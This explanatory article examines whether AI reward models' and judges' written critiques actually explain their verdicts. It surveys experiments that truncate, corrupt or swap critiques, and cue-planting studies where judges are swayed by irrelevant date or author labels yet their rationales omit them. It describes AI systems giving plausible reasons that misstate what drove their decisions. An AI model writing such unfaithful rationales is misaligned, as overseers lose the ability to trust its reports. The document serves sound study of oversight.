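# Do the written reasons of AI reward models explain their verdicts?

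## What are a reward model's written reasons, and when are they faithful?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks responses, usually those of another language model. Developers use the scores to train that model, called the policy. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards responses like those that scored well. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the shift depends on how far each response scores above or below the average for its prompt. A small but consistent bias in the scores is therefore enough to steer the policy.

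Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer, for example by verifying a sum or running tests on code. *R-Align* (2026) describes RLHF as still indispensable for subjective tasks that no program can check. For these tasks, the reward model stands in for human opinion. Developers also use reward models to choose among finished answers, for instance by sampling 32 and keeping the highest-rated one.

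### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a number and no text. To build one, developers typically take a language model, remove the layer that chooses the next word, and fit a "linear head" that converts the model's internal state into a single value. Training then pushes apart the scores of preferred and rejected responses, as *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) explains. A generative reward model keeps the word-choosing layer and writes its assessment out, usually as a critique together with a verdict. (The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts as generative a model whose reward is just the probability of a token. Such a model leaves no reasons to examine.)

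Suppose a user asks what twelve notebooks cost at 3.40 euros each, with 15% off orders of ten or more. Response A is one line of plain text that gives twelve times 3.40 as 38.80 and the discounted total as 32.98. Response B has a heading, a numbered list and a total in bold, and it subtracts 6.12 from 40.80 to get 34.68. B is right, while A applies the discount correctly but gets the multiplication wrong. A scalar model might score A at 0.4 and B at 1.9, and a person could only guess from those scores whether the arithmetic or the formatting made the difference. A generative model might write that A multiplies wrongly, and then choose B.

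That seems to remove the need to guess, and developers present it that way. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who introduce a generative reward model in *Think Twice*, write that such models explain before they score, "improving transparency and often robustness". *RationalRewards* (2026) applies the idea to generated images and promises "transparent rationales" in place of "opaque scalar scoring". Developers also use the approach to train large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from China, describes replacing scalar reward models with a generative one for hard-to-verify tasks, with the policy network itself serving as the reward model.

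Not everyone accepts that written reasons make a reward model's verdicts transparent. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that generative reward models remain prone to post-hoc rationalization, meaning that they write reasons to fit a verdict reached on other grounds. Training often does little to prevent this, since developers may check the verdict and leave the free-form reasoning unsupervised, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). If the reasons don't explain the verdict, someone who reads them is worse off in one respect than someone who sees only the score, because the reasons suggest a wrong explanation.

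A verdict can concern one response or a pair. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two common formats for single responses: a rating from 0 to 10, and a True or False for each item on a list of weighted criteria. With True or False verdicts, the reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If "the total is correct" has weight 3 and "the working is shown" has weight 1, response A, which meets only the second criterion, earns 1/4, and response B, which meets both, earns 1.

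A pairwise verdict instead names the better response. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* must end with "Assistant 1" or "Assistant 2" and may not declare a tie. Its developers can convert these choices into numbers by comparing every response with every other and computing Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In all these formats the training algorithm uses only the verdict, so training runs the same way even when the critique is unrelated to the verdict.

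### Critique first or verdict first

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from everything that comes before. Zhang and colleagues distinguish judges that write a critique before the verdict, judges that write it afterward, and judges that write only a verdict. The critique can affect the verdict only if it is written first, because only then is it part of the input from which the model computes the verdict. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports different scores for the two orders and conjectures that this is the cause.

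A critique written before the verdict can influence it, but may not. Both responses are still in the model's context, so the model may compute the verdict from them without using the critique. Influence can also do harm, as Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead a weaker judge to a wrong verdict.

Some judges write hundreds of words of chain of thought before their visible output, which may give the verdict first and the critique second. The critique then comes too late to affect the verdict, but the chain of thought can affect it, so anyone who wants to know what the verdict is based on would have to examine the chain of thought.

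### Two paths from the input to the verdict

When a judge writes its critique before its verdict, the input (the user's question, the responses, the instructions and any labels attached to them) can affect the verdict in two ways. It can shape the critique, which in turn shapes the verdict, and it can affect the verdict directly, because the model still has the whole input available then. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) described these two effects using terms from causal mediation analysis. The direct effect is how much a change in the input alters the answer while the written reasoning stays fixed, and the indirect effect is how much the change alters the answer through the reasoning.

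*CASE* (2026) draws a strict definition from this picture, under which reasoning is faithful if the input influences the answer only through the written text. This standard is hard to meet for a judge that has both responses in its context. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already argued against all-or-nothing definitions. They reasoned that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so there is nearly always a case where it departs from the model's process. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

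Causal faithfulness, understood as a matter of degree, makes two requirements of a judge:

- **Dependence:** the verdict depends on the reasons in the critique. If someone changes those reasons and leaves the input alone, the verdict changes to match.
- **Disclosure:** the critique names what moved the verdict.

A verdict can depend fully on the written critique even when the critique doesn't disclose what decided the verdict. Suppose that neat layout biases the notebook judge before it writes anything. When response B has the neat layout, the judge writes a critique that points out A's multiplication error, and it chooses B. When response A has the heading, list and bold type instead, and the sums are unchanged, the judge writes that A is clear and complete, never mentions the error, and chooses A. In both runs the verdict follows the critique, and if an experimenter pasted in a different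 critique, the verdict would follow that one. But the layout decided the outcome by changing what the judge wrote, and neither critique mentions layout.

Conversely, a critique can accurately explain a verdict without having influenced it. For example, a judge that writes its verdict first may choose B because of the arithmetic and then correctly give the arithmetic as its reason.

Something like the layout case turns up in measurements on question answering. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, and looked at chains of reasoning that did not mention the hint. Write p(x, c) for the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer when it has question x and reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the question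 with the hint and the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. Then:

- direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models and on all three datasets. In Llama-3-8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the three datasets. So the hint had an effect through text that did not mention it. However, the model that checked whether a chain mentioned the hint had a recall of only 31%, so some of these chains probably did mention it.

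Zaman and Srivastava read their results as a defence of written reasoning. They argue that text carrying part of a hint's effect is more than decoration, and that a short text cannot list every influence, so an omission may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. In support, they found that when they sampled sixteen chains per question from one model, Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one acknowledged the professor was nearly 0.9. Extra samples made little difference in the small models when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful text is fair for research on how models reason, but it helps an auditor of reward decisions less, because a verdict normally comes with a single critique and the auditor cannot see the others the judge might have written.

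Disclosure is also separate from fairness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a perfectly faithful judge as one whose verdicts stay stable when an irrelevant label moves from one response to the other, and which acknowledges such labels when relevant. That stability is desirable, but it concerns the quality of the verdict rather than the faithfulness of the written reasons. If a judge writes "I chose B because it has bold type", and did so for that reason, its critique is faithful even though it judged poorly.

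### Four properties that people mistake for faithfulness

Papers on reward models use the word "faithful" loosely. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, uses "faithful evaluation" when discussing methods that supervise whether rationales are correct. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses "logical faithfulness" for rationales that lead necessarily to the final label. Both properties are desirable, but a rationale can have them without explaining why the reward model reached its verdict.

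*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to a reader, regardless of what produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it must be kept separate from faithfulness, and they point out that human ratings of explanations can only measure plausibility, because the raters do not know how the model reached its output. They give the example of a court that relies on a prediction of reoffending, where an explanation that convinces the court but misdescribes the model may be the worst case. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call this failure "rationalization bias" when AI judges systematically write persuasive explanations that cite features which did not cause the decision.

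*Rationale-verdict consistency* is whether the written rationale supports the verdict. Zhang and colleagues measure it by asking a second model whether the critique supports the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators, or a model trained to recognise what follows from a text, infer the verdict from the rationale alone. Consistency is weak evidence that the verdict depends on the rationale, because a judge can choose a response by some shortcut and then write a critique that favours it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested models that fill in a checklist and then give a decision. The decision usually matched the model's own checklist more often than it matched the checklist after an edit. Zhang and colleagues also found that consistency was higher in seven of eight settings when the critique came after the verdict, even though a critique written then could not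 have influenced the verdict.

*Groundedness* is whether the rationale's claims about a response are true of that response. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checks this by breaking a rationale into single claims and testing whether the cited evidence supports each one. Even a true claim may have played no part in the verdict. If a judge rejects a response because of a flaw the response doesn't have, its critique is wrong about the response but can still accurately describe why the judge rejected it.

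*Agreement with reference reasons* means that the rationale gives the same reasons as human experts or a stronger model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* matches a judge's reasons with human ones item by item, and *R-Align* compares rationales with reference judgments. Sun and colleagues object that a rationale may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while resting on unsupported claims. Jacovi and Goldberg identified early on a further problem for measuring causal faithfulness, which is that human reference answers reflect what people think should influence a model's decision rather than what did influence it.

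Suppose an expert has compared notebook responses A and B and given one reason for preferring B, which is that A multiplies wrongly. Suppose also that we know the real cause of each verdict, though nobody can in practice. Each critique below then fails on one of these properties and passes on the other four.

| Critique | Verdict | What moved the verdict | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong, so its total is wrong. B's total is right." | B | B's layout. With the layouts swapped, the judge chooses A. | Causal faithfulness |
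| "Product: A no, B yes." | B | A's wrong product | Plausibility: the reader gets no figures and no argument |
| "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong, so its total is wrong. B's total is right." | A | A's wrong product, but the judge always enters the letter of the worse response | Rationale-verdict consistency |
| "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong and also forgets the discount. B's total is right." | B | Both of the stated flaws | Groundedness: A did take off the 15% |
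| "B sets out its steps in a list, which makes the sum easy to check. A does not." | B | B's layout | Agreement with reference reasons |

The judge that enters the wrong letter may seem out of place here, because its verdict does depend on its stated reasons. A critique that faulted B would make it answer B, and the reasons do identify what influenced the verdict. The error occurs when the judge converts those reasons into a letter. This case is contrived. In practice, when a verdict contradicts its critique, something other than the critique probably produced it.

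A careful reader can catch several of these faults. Checking response A shows that the claim about the discount is invented, and the wrong letter is visible in the text. But reading can't reveal the fault when the critique cites the multiplication and the judge actually chose B because of the layout. Every statement in that critique is true, the expert would agree with it, and a judge that had chosen B for its arithmetic could have written the same words. A comparison with the expert's reason would even rank it above the critique that gives layout as the reason. To tell the two kinds of judge apart, an experimenter has to change the responses or the critique and run the judge again.

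## Does the verdict change when the written reasoning is changed?

Any text that comes before a judge's verdict can affect it, even text the judge did not write. An experimenter can therefore shorten, edit or replace the critique while keeping the question and responses the same, then let the judge continue to its verdict. The results are evidence about dependence, the requirement that the verdict change when the reasons change.

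Researchers developed most of these tests on question answering, where a model reasons and then picks an answer. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have cut short or replaced the written critiques of a trained generative reward model. Causal studies of judges have tended to change something else, such as the source labels that Tapwal and colleagues attached to summaries. Conclusions about reward models therefore rest partly on inference from other tasks.

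### Cutting the critique short

The notebook judge writes "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong, so its total is wrong. B's total is right" and then chooses B. An experimenter can keep only the first sentence, or nothing, and ask for the verdict immediately. If the judge still chooses B with nothing written, it did not need the critique to reach that verdict. If it chooses A with nothing written but B once the sentence about the multiplication is restored, that sentence changed the verdict.

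In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test that later researchers built on. They used a 175-billion-parameter model tuned to be a helpful assistant, and sampled 100 chains of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after each sentence, asked for an answer, and counted how often it matched the answer after the full chain. The full chain changed the model's initial answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

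How much the answers depended on the written reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers were the second most sensitive to truncation. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the answers were more sensitive than on four sets where reasoning helped. A judge's accuracy therefore can't show how much its verdicts depend on its critiques, since a critique may change many verdicts while improving few of them.

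Lanham and colleagues also found that larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning on most tasks. They suggest that a model relies on this reasoning when it cannot do the task without it. Their models are several generations old, but the same pattern may hold for judges. A strong judge that can identify the better response without writing a critique may depend little on the critique it writes.

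Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* with Qwen3 models, which write long chains of thought. They forced an answer after every sentence on multiple-choice questions, maths problems, search queries and choices between software tools. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. On multiple-choice and maths questions, the model also switched to another answer and back within a few sentences about three times per chain. An experimenter who cuts off a critique at a single point may mistake one of these brief switches for a decision.

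The title claims more than the measurements support. If the answer doesn't change, the model could have given it without the later sentences, but those sentences may have been a check rather than an explanation. Suppose the notebook judge leans towards B from the start, recomputes 12 × 3.40, and confirms that A has it wrong. The judge would choose B if forced to answer either before or after the calculation, but a different product would have changed its verdict.

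Forcing an answer can also make the answer worse. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a study of when reasoning models can safely stop early, describes two models trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. On school maths problems, they wrote fewer than 200 tokens of reasoning and worked out the solution in their visible response. Answers forced straight after the complete reasoning were 6.0 and 13.0 points less accurate than the models' own responses. Anyone who compared a verdict forced after a truncated critique with the judge's ordinary verdict would count any such loss as an effect of truncation. The fair comparison is with a verdict forced in the same way after the full critique.

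### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of a chain of reasoning with an error in it, then let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The original model had multiplied the two and chosen 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. On all eight question sets, answers were more sensitive to mistakes than to truncation, which only removes content.

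If the verdict changes to match the mistake, this shows that the judge used the altered sentence. An unchanged verdict has at least two possible explanations, because the judge writes the rest of the critique itself. It may have ignored the sentence, or it may have corrected the error later, which would suggest that it was comparing its text with the responses. Reading the rest of the critique helps to show which happened.

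The mistake also has to be believable. If a judge dismisses an obvious error, we learn little about how it uses its ordinary critiques. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that plants misleading reasoning in reasoning models, screens out errors that are too blatant and reasoning that supports more than one wrong option.

### Paraphrase and filler

Paraphrasing a critique changes its wording but keeps its reasons, so the verdict should stay the same. If it changes, the judge is responding to phrasing or length, or the change is due to chance. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased chains of thought to test whether models encode information in their word choice that a human reader would miss. Accuracy was similar with the paraphrases, which is evidence against such hidden information being the reason chains of thought improve accuracy.

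The paraphrase works as a control only if it changes the wording and keeps the reasoning the same. For its own tests on corrupted reasoning, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) instructs the paraphrasing model to keep every name and number unchanged and not to add or remove any steps. A paraphrase of the notebook critique that dropped "12 × 3.40" would remove a reason.

A critique might help a judge even if its words contribute nothing, because each extra token gives a language model more computation before it has to answer. Replacing the reasoning with filler tests this. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question. The dots did not improve accuracy over no reasoning, and on two datasets accuracy fell slightly. If a judge did as well with dots as with its critique, the benefit would come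 from the extra computation alone. If it did worse, it might need the words, or the dots might have disrupted it, since such input is rare in training.

### Substituting the opposite critique

The strongest intervention is to give the judge a critique that supports the response it rejected. For the notebook judge, which rejected A, an accurate critique of this kind might read: "A takes off the 15% correctly and answers in one line. B uses a heading and a list for a simple sum."

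Suppose an experimenter has a judge's critiques and verdicts for 200 pairs of responses and collects new verdicts under three conditions:

| Text in the critique's place | Verdicts that change | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own critique, with the verdict sampled again | 10 | 5% |
| A paraphrase of that critique | 12 | 6% |
| A critique that argues for the other response | 70 | 35% |

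The opposite critique changes 70 of the 200 verdicts and leaves 130 (65%) the same. Its content doesn't account for all 70 changes, because some verdicts change even when the reasons stay the same. Paraphrasing the critique changes 12 verdicts, through chance variation and any effect of the new wording. Subtracting those 12 from the 70 leaves 58 changes due to content, or 29 percentage points. (The paraphrases changed only two more verdicts than resampling did, which is too few to show that wording matters.) The 58 is a net figure, so we can't identify which verdicts changed because of content. A judge that took its verdicts entirely from the critique would change nearly all 200, and one that ignored the critique would change about 12.

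The 58 changes show that an opposing critique can change this judge's verdicts, but not whether the judge's own critiques affected them. Testing that requires deleting the critiques as well as swapping them. Suppose the experimenter deletes them and only 14 verdicts change. Then the judge would have reached nearly all of its verdicts without writing anything, even though an opposing critique could overturn more than a quarter of them.

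One objection to the swap is that the judge would never have written the substituted text. The judge may treat such text as a mistake and discount it, in which case the test understates how much the judge relies on its usual critiques. If the odd text instead disrupts its verdict, the test overstates that reliance. A paraphrase controls for unfamiliar wording but not for an unfamiliar opinion, since it still expresses the judge's own. One remedy is to sample many critiques from the judge and use one that favours the other response. That limits the test to pairs on which the judge's critiques disagree, where its verdicts are also likely to be least stable.

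Another objection is that a verdict can change with the critique even if the original critique left out some of the reasons for the verdict. The layout-biased notebook judge, for example, would follow the swapped critique. To find an influence like layout, experimenters have to change the input, for instance by adding cue labels to the responses.

### How often verdicts change on their own

The 10 changes under resampling are the example's noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed. Experimenters have to measure it for their own judge and task, as the results of *Jagged Judges* (2026) illustrate. Researchers at Meta ran nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a response is unsafe or whether a human wrote a text. In one test, they repeated each judgment ten times with identical input. For models with an adjustable temperature, they set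 it to 0, so that the model always chose its most probable next token and should in principle have given the same output each time.

The verdicts still changed, at rates from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. When the researchers added a random 64-character string to the instructions, labelled as something to ignore, between 2.4% and 11.8% of verdicts changed. Reversing the order of two opposing arguments changed between 1.9% and 6.4% of verdicts.

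How often verdicts change without a meaningful change to the input also depends on the task. On AEGIS, a dataset of safe-or-unsafe judgments, identical reruns changed 9.0% of verdicts and random strings changed 15.1%, averaged over the nine judges. For a two-way verdict on whether political answers hedge, both figures were 0.1%. If swapping the critique changed 12% of verdicts, that would be a clear effect on the hedging task but perhaps no effect on AEGIS. The researchers chose borderline items, so an ordinary mix of responses would probably show lower rates.

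Even if a judge's average score is stable, an experimenter still needs to measure how often its verdicts change when the reasoning hasn't been edited. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test suite that shows a judge every pair of answers in both orders and counts how often the two verdicts disagree. Across ten evaluations of Qwen3-4B, the overall score varied by only about 0.0015, yet the model gave inconsistent preferences on 12.6% of the easier pairs and 38.8% of the harder ones. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the experimenter has to compare verdicts pair by pair.

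*Jagged Judges* also includes a test that resembles the opposite critique. After a judge gave its verdict, the researchers replied with one counterargument, which changed 19.4% of two-way verdicts and 5.8% of ratings on a five-point scale, counting only rating changes of at least two points. The counterargument came from another speaker, so the result measures how readily a judge gives way rather than how much it uses its own critique. Across the scripted kinds of pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label.

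### Corrupting rationales passed between models

The best-controlled test of replacing the reasons comes from question-answering systems in which one model proposes an answer with a rationale and a second model, the verifier, judges whether the evidence supports the answer. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) kept the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and varied only the rationale. It used 400 questions that require facts from several documents, with a DeepSeek model in both roles. For each question, a language model wrote a paraphrase of the rationale, a version with a key name, date or place swapped, and a version that implied a different answer.

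The table gives the percentage of verdicts ("supported" or "not supported") that differed from the verdict with the original rationale.

| Question set | Same input, run again | Paraphrase | No rationale | Swapped detail | Conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (200 questions) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| HotpotQA (100) | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (100) | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 |

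Paraphrasing the rationale changes verdicts barely more often than the noise floor, while corrupting it changes them far more often. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, removing the rationale had almost no effect, so a bad rationale could overturn verdicts that a good one had hardly affected. This matches the invented example in which deleting the rationale changes few verdicts and substituting another changes many.

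A language model wrote the altered rationales, and Zhang and Wu checked them by hand. They found that 42 of the 48 corruptions were valid. Of the 50 paraphrases, 36 strictly preserved the meaning and another seven came close. None of those 43 changed a verdict.

The size of the corruption effect depended heavily on the verifier's instructions. In the runs behind the table, the verifier was instructed to consider whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence. When it had to judge only whether the evidence supported the answer, corrupted rationales changed 10% to 22% of verdicts and paraphrases changed at most 2.5%. In a further run on HotpotQA, the verifier gave separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale. It accepted the answer in 84% to 90% of the corrupted cases but called the rationale faithful in only 11% to 12%, and its overall verdict followed its verdict on the rationale.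 Many of the changes in the table probably occurred because the verifier was marking down a bad rationale, not because the rationale had misled it. A reward model's task is to evaluate responses, not its own critique, so the results from the answer-only prompt are the better guide to how such a model might behave.

Other verifiers differed widely on HotpotQA. Corrupted rationales changed 75% to 77% of verdicts when a Qwen model was the verifier, 28% when it was Claude, and only 2% to 8% when it was DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Zhang and Wu suggest that R1 may reconstruct the reasoning from the evidence and discount the rationale it receives. A good judge often has to do this. For example, if a critique wrongly claims that response B's total is incorrect, the judge should check B and find that the total is right.

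A verdict can survive a swapped critique because the judge reread the responses carefully. This supports the verdict, but it doesn't show that the critique explains it, because the verdict rests on the rereading. Experimenters can distinguish careful rereading from indifference to the critique by checking which verdicts survive. A careful judge should keep its verdict when the new critique makes false claims, and should change it more often when the critique correctly identifies a serious flaw the judge had missed.

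In ten of the audited cases, the main verifier accepted an answer despite a corrupted rationale. A person who did not know the verdict found the output unsupported or unclear in nine of them, so these acceptances were not always a sign of careful checking.

### Judging with and without written reasoning

Removing reasoning altogether is the easiest intervention on judges, because many models have a setting for it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen 3 models with and without "thinking mode", in which the model writes a chain of thought before its verdict. They used RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known preferences, and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives percentages for the 4B model.

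| RewardBench category | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Same choice after reordering, thinking off | Same choice after reordering, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 76.4 | 96.4 |

These figures give a lower limit on how many verdicts depend on the written reasoning. Accuracy on the Reasoning pairs rose by 19 points, so at least 19 in every 100 verdicts differ between the two modes. The true number is higher if some verdicts also changed from right to wrong. On the easy Chat pairs, accuracy rose by one point, which could mean that almost no verdicts changed or that many changed and cancelled out.

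Thinking also made the judge more consistent under other irrelevant changes. When the worse response was padded with extra words, for example, average consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. Some of these gains may come from less random variation between runs. Jayarao and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations and sampled at a slightly higher temperature with thinking off, and their comparison does not include how consistent the judge was when rerun on identical inputs.

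Two results show limits to the benefit. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety in both modes, so written reasoning didn't make up for its lack of ability. On Safety, the 4B model scored higher with a written rubric and no thinking (95.3%) than with thinking and no rubric (87.7%).

Feng and colleagues found a similar benefit from fixed criteria. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high made its preferences somewhat more consistent. It helped more to have a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, which cut inconsistent preferences by 16.1%. They think judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next. If so, a new critique for each pair may describe standards that the judge did not apply to the previous pair.

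Asking a judge for a short rationale helps much less reliably than switching on thinking. *PRIMEAPE* compares twelve judges with and without a rationale before each verdict, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. It scores them by macro-F1, which is out of 100 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. When judges assessed all five criteria in one call, rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points. When judges assessed each criterion in a separate call, rationales lowered the average score by 1.5 points, with the largest drop, 4.6 points, on truthfulness.

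Even the gain in joint calls came mainly from three weak judges that often failed to produce a verdict a program could read. They gained 7.0 points on average, and their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. Six of the other nine judges got worse. The study used one completion per judge, so it didn't measure how much results vary between runs, and small differences for individual judges may be due to chance.

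These results may differ from those of Jayarao and colleagues because the models wrote different kinds of text. A chain of thought can work through a maths problem step by step, and the largest gains were on pairs where such work helps. The *PRIMEAPE* rationales averaged 33 words in joint calls and 65 in separate ones, and many concerned matters such as which response sounds more natural. If this explanation is right, a verdict may depend much more on the step-by-step working than on a short critique that the judge shows to a reader.

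All of these comparisons are between verdicts made with written reasoning and verdicts made without it. They show that writing out reasoning changes verdicts on some tasks, but they can't show which reasons changed them, because the two conditions differ in the amount of computation as well as in content.

### The nearest test on a trained reward model

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, came close to swapping a trained reward model's critiques. Their model, LatentGRM, learned from written evaluations. It reads a question, a rubric and two responses, generates about 75 vectors instead of writing an evaluation of some 660 tokens, and then names the better response. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the model's representations of words.

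The researchers took 398 pairs from RewardBench and edited one criterion of each rubric to favour a particular response. With the edited rubric in the prompt throughout, the log-odds of choosing that response (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices) rose by 4.58 on average. The researchers then restored the original rubric to the prompt and replayed the vectors that the model had generated under the edited one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, which multiplies the odds by about 16.

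The replayed vectors reproduced about 60% of the full shift, although the prompt no longer contained the edit. Vectors from a rubric whose criterion had only been paraphrased had a much smaller effect. Yuan and colleagues also replayed part of the sequence, adding a tenth at a time. The early vectors had little effect, and the shift grew as more were added. In this model, the intermediate steps carried much of the rubric's effect on the choice.

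Nobody can read those vectors as a critique, and the researchers measured shifts in probability rather than counting changed verdicts. Their accuracy results also suggest that a reward model doesn't need to write out its evaluations. With five votes per pair, the 8B version averaged 69.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for a model of the same size that was trained on the same data but wrote out its evaluations.

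We can reasonably infer from this experiment, and from Zhang and Wu's corrupted rationales, that opposite critiques would change some of a trained generative reward model's verdicts by more than the noise floor, but we don't know how many. The verifiers in Zhang and Wu's tests ranged from 2% to 77% on a single set of questions, and training that rewards only correct verdicts could make a model rely more on its critique or teach it to work around the critique.

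## Do judges mention the irrelevant cues that sway them?

Researchers test for influences that a critique leaves out, such as layout in the case of the notebook judge, by changing the input. They attach an irrelevant label to a response, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the label.

The method of planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions it comes from question answering. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased models towards particular answers and found that the models' chains of thought justified those answers without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) hid the answer in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

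### Swapping labels between two fixed responses

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied this test to two judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, by the same three researchers and two colleagues, extended it to six. Both studies used 100 pairs of responses from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit users' simple explanations, and 100 from LitBench, a dataset of short stories written to a prompt.

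The judge sees the question, both responses, and then a one-sentence label for each response. One pair of labels dates Response 1 to 2025 and Response 2 to 1950. Other labels describe the response's author as an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, or give the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The judge picks the better response and gives a brief reason. The researchers then swap the two labels, change nothing else, and run the judge again.

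Both papers define the verdict shift rate as the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the labels swap. What their tables report is a net figure:

- verdict shift = share of pairs where the judge picks Response 1 under one labelling − the same share with the labels swapped

GPT-4o, for instance, picked the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025, and in 42 when it was labelled 1950. The shift is 30 points, so at least 30 verdicts changed. More may have changed, since 35 changes towards the newer date and 5 away from it would also give a shift of 30. A judge that always picks the first response would have a shift of zero, so the measure doesn't count a simple preference for one position.

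The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the label, averaged over the two labellings. In *The Silent Judge* it was zero for both judges under every label.

### Large shifts, few mentions

The table gives some results from *The Judge Who Never Admits*. A positive shift means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels | Dataset | Judge | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales that mention the label (%) |
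|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | ELI5 | GPT-4o | 30 | 0 |
| 2025 / 1950 | ELI5 | Llama3-70B | 37 | 0 |
| 2025 / 1950 | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 |
| 2025 / 1950 | ELI5 | Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46 |
| 2025 / 1950 | LitBench | Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0 |
| 2025 / 1950 | LitBench | Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0 |
| Human / language model | LitBench | Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 1.5 |
| Educated / uneducated | LitBench | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13 |
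| Black / white | ELI5 | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46 |
| Black / white | ELI5 | Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 25 |

Claude-3-Haiku changed its verdict on at least 71 of 100 pairs of stories when the dates were swapped, but none of its rationales mentioned a date. Some texts were also labeled as written by a human or a language model, and no judge mentioned these labels in more than 2% of its rationales on either dataset.

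Judges mentioned labels more often on ELI5, in 10% of rationales on average, compared with 2% on LitBench. Their verdicts also shifted less on ELI5, by 18 points on average compared with 23. The paper suggests that judges rely more on shortcuts when a task has no clear standard. Judges may also mention labels more on ELI5 because a date or a qualification has some bearing on whether a factual answer is right, which gives them a defensible reason to cite it, whereas the year a story was written doesn't make it worse.

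The ethnicity labels don't fit that second explanation. Qwen3-235B's ELI5 rationales mentioned them 46% of the time, although swapping them hardly affected its verdicts. These mentions are hard to interpret because the acknowledgment rate doesn't distinguish rationales that rely on a label from those that mention it only to dismiss it.

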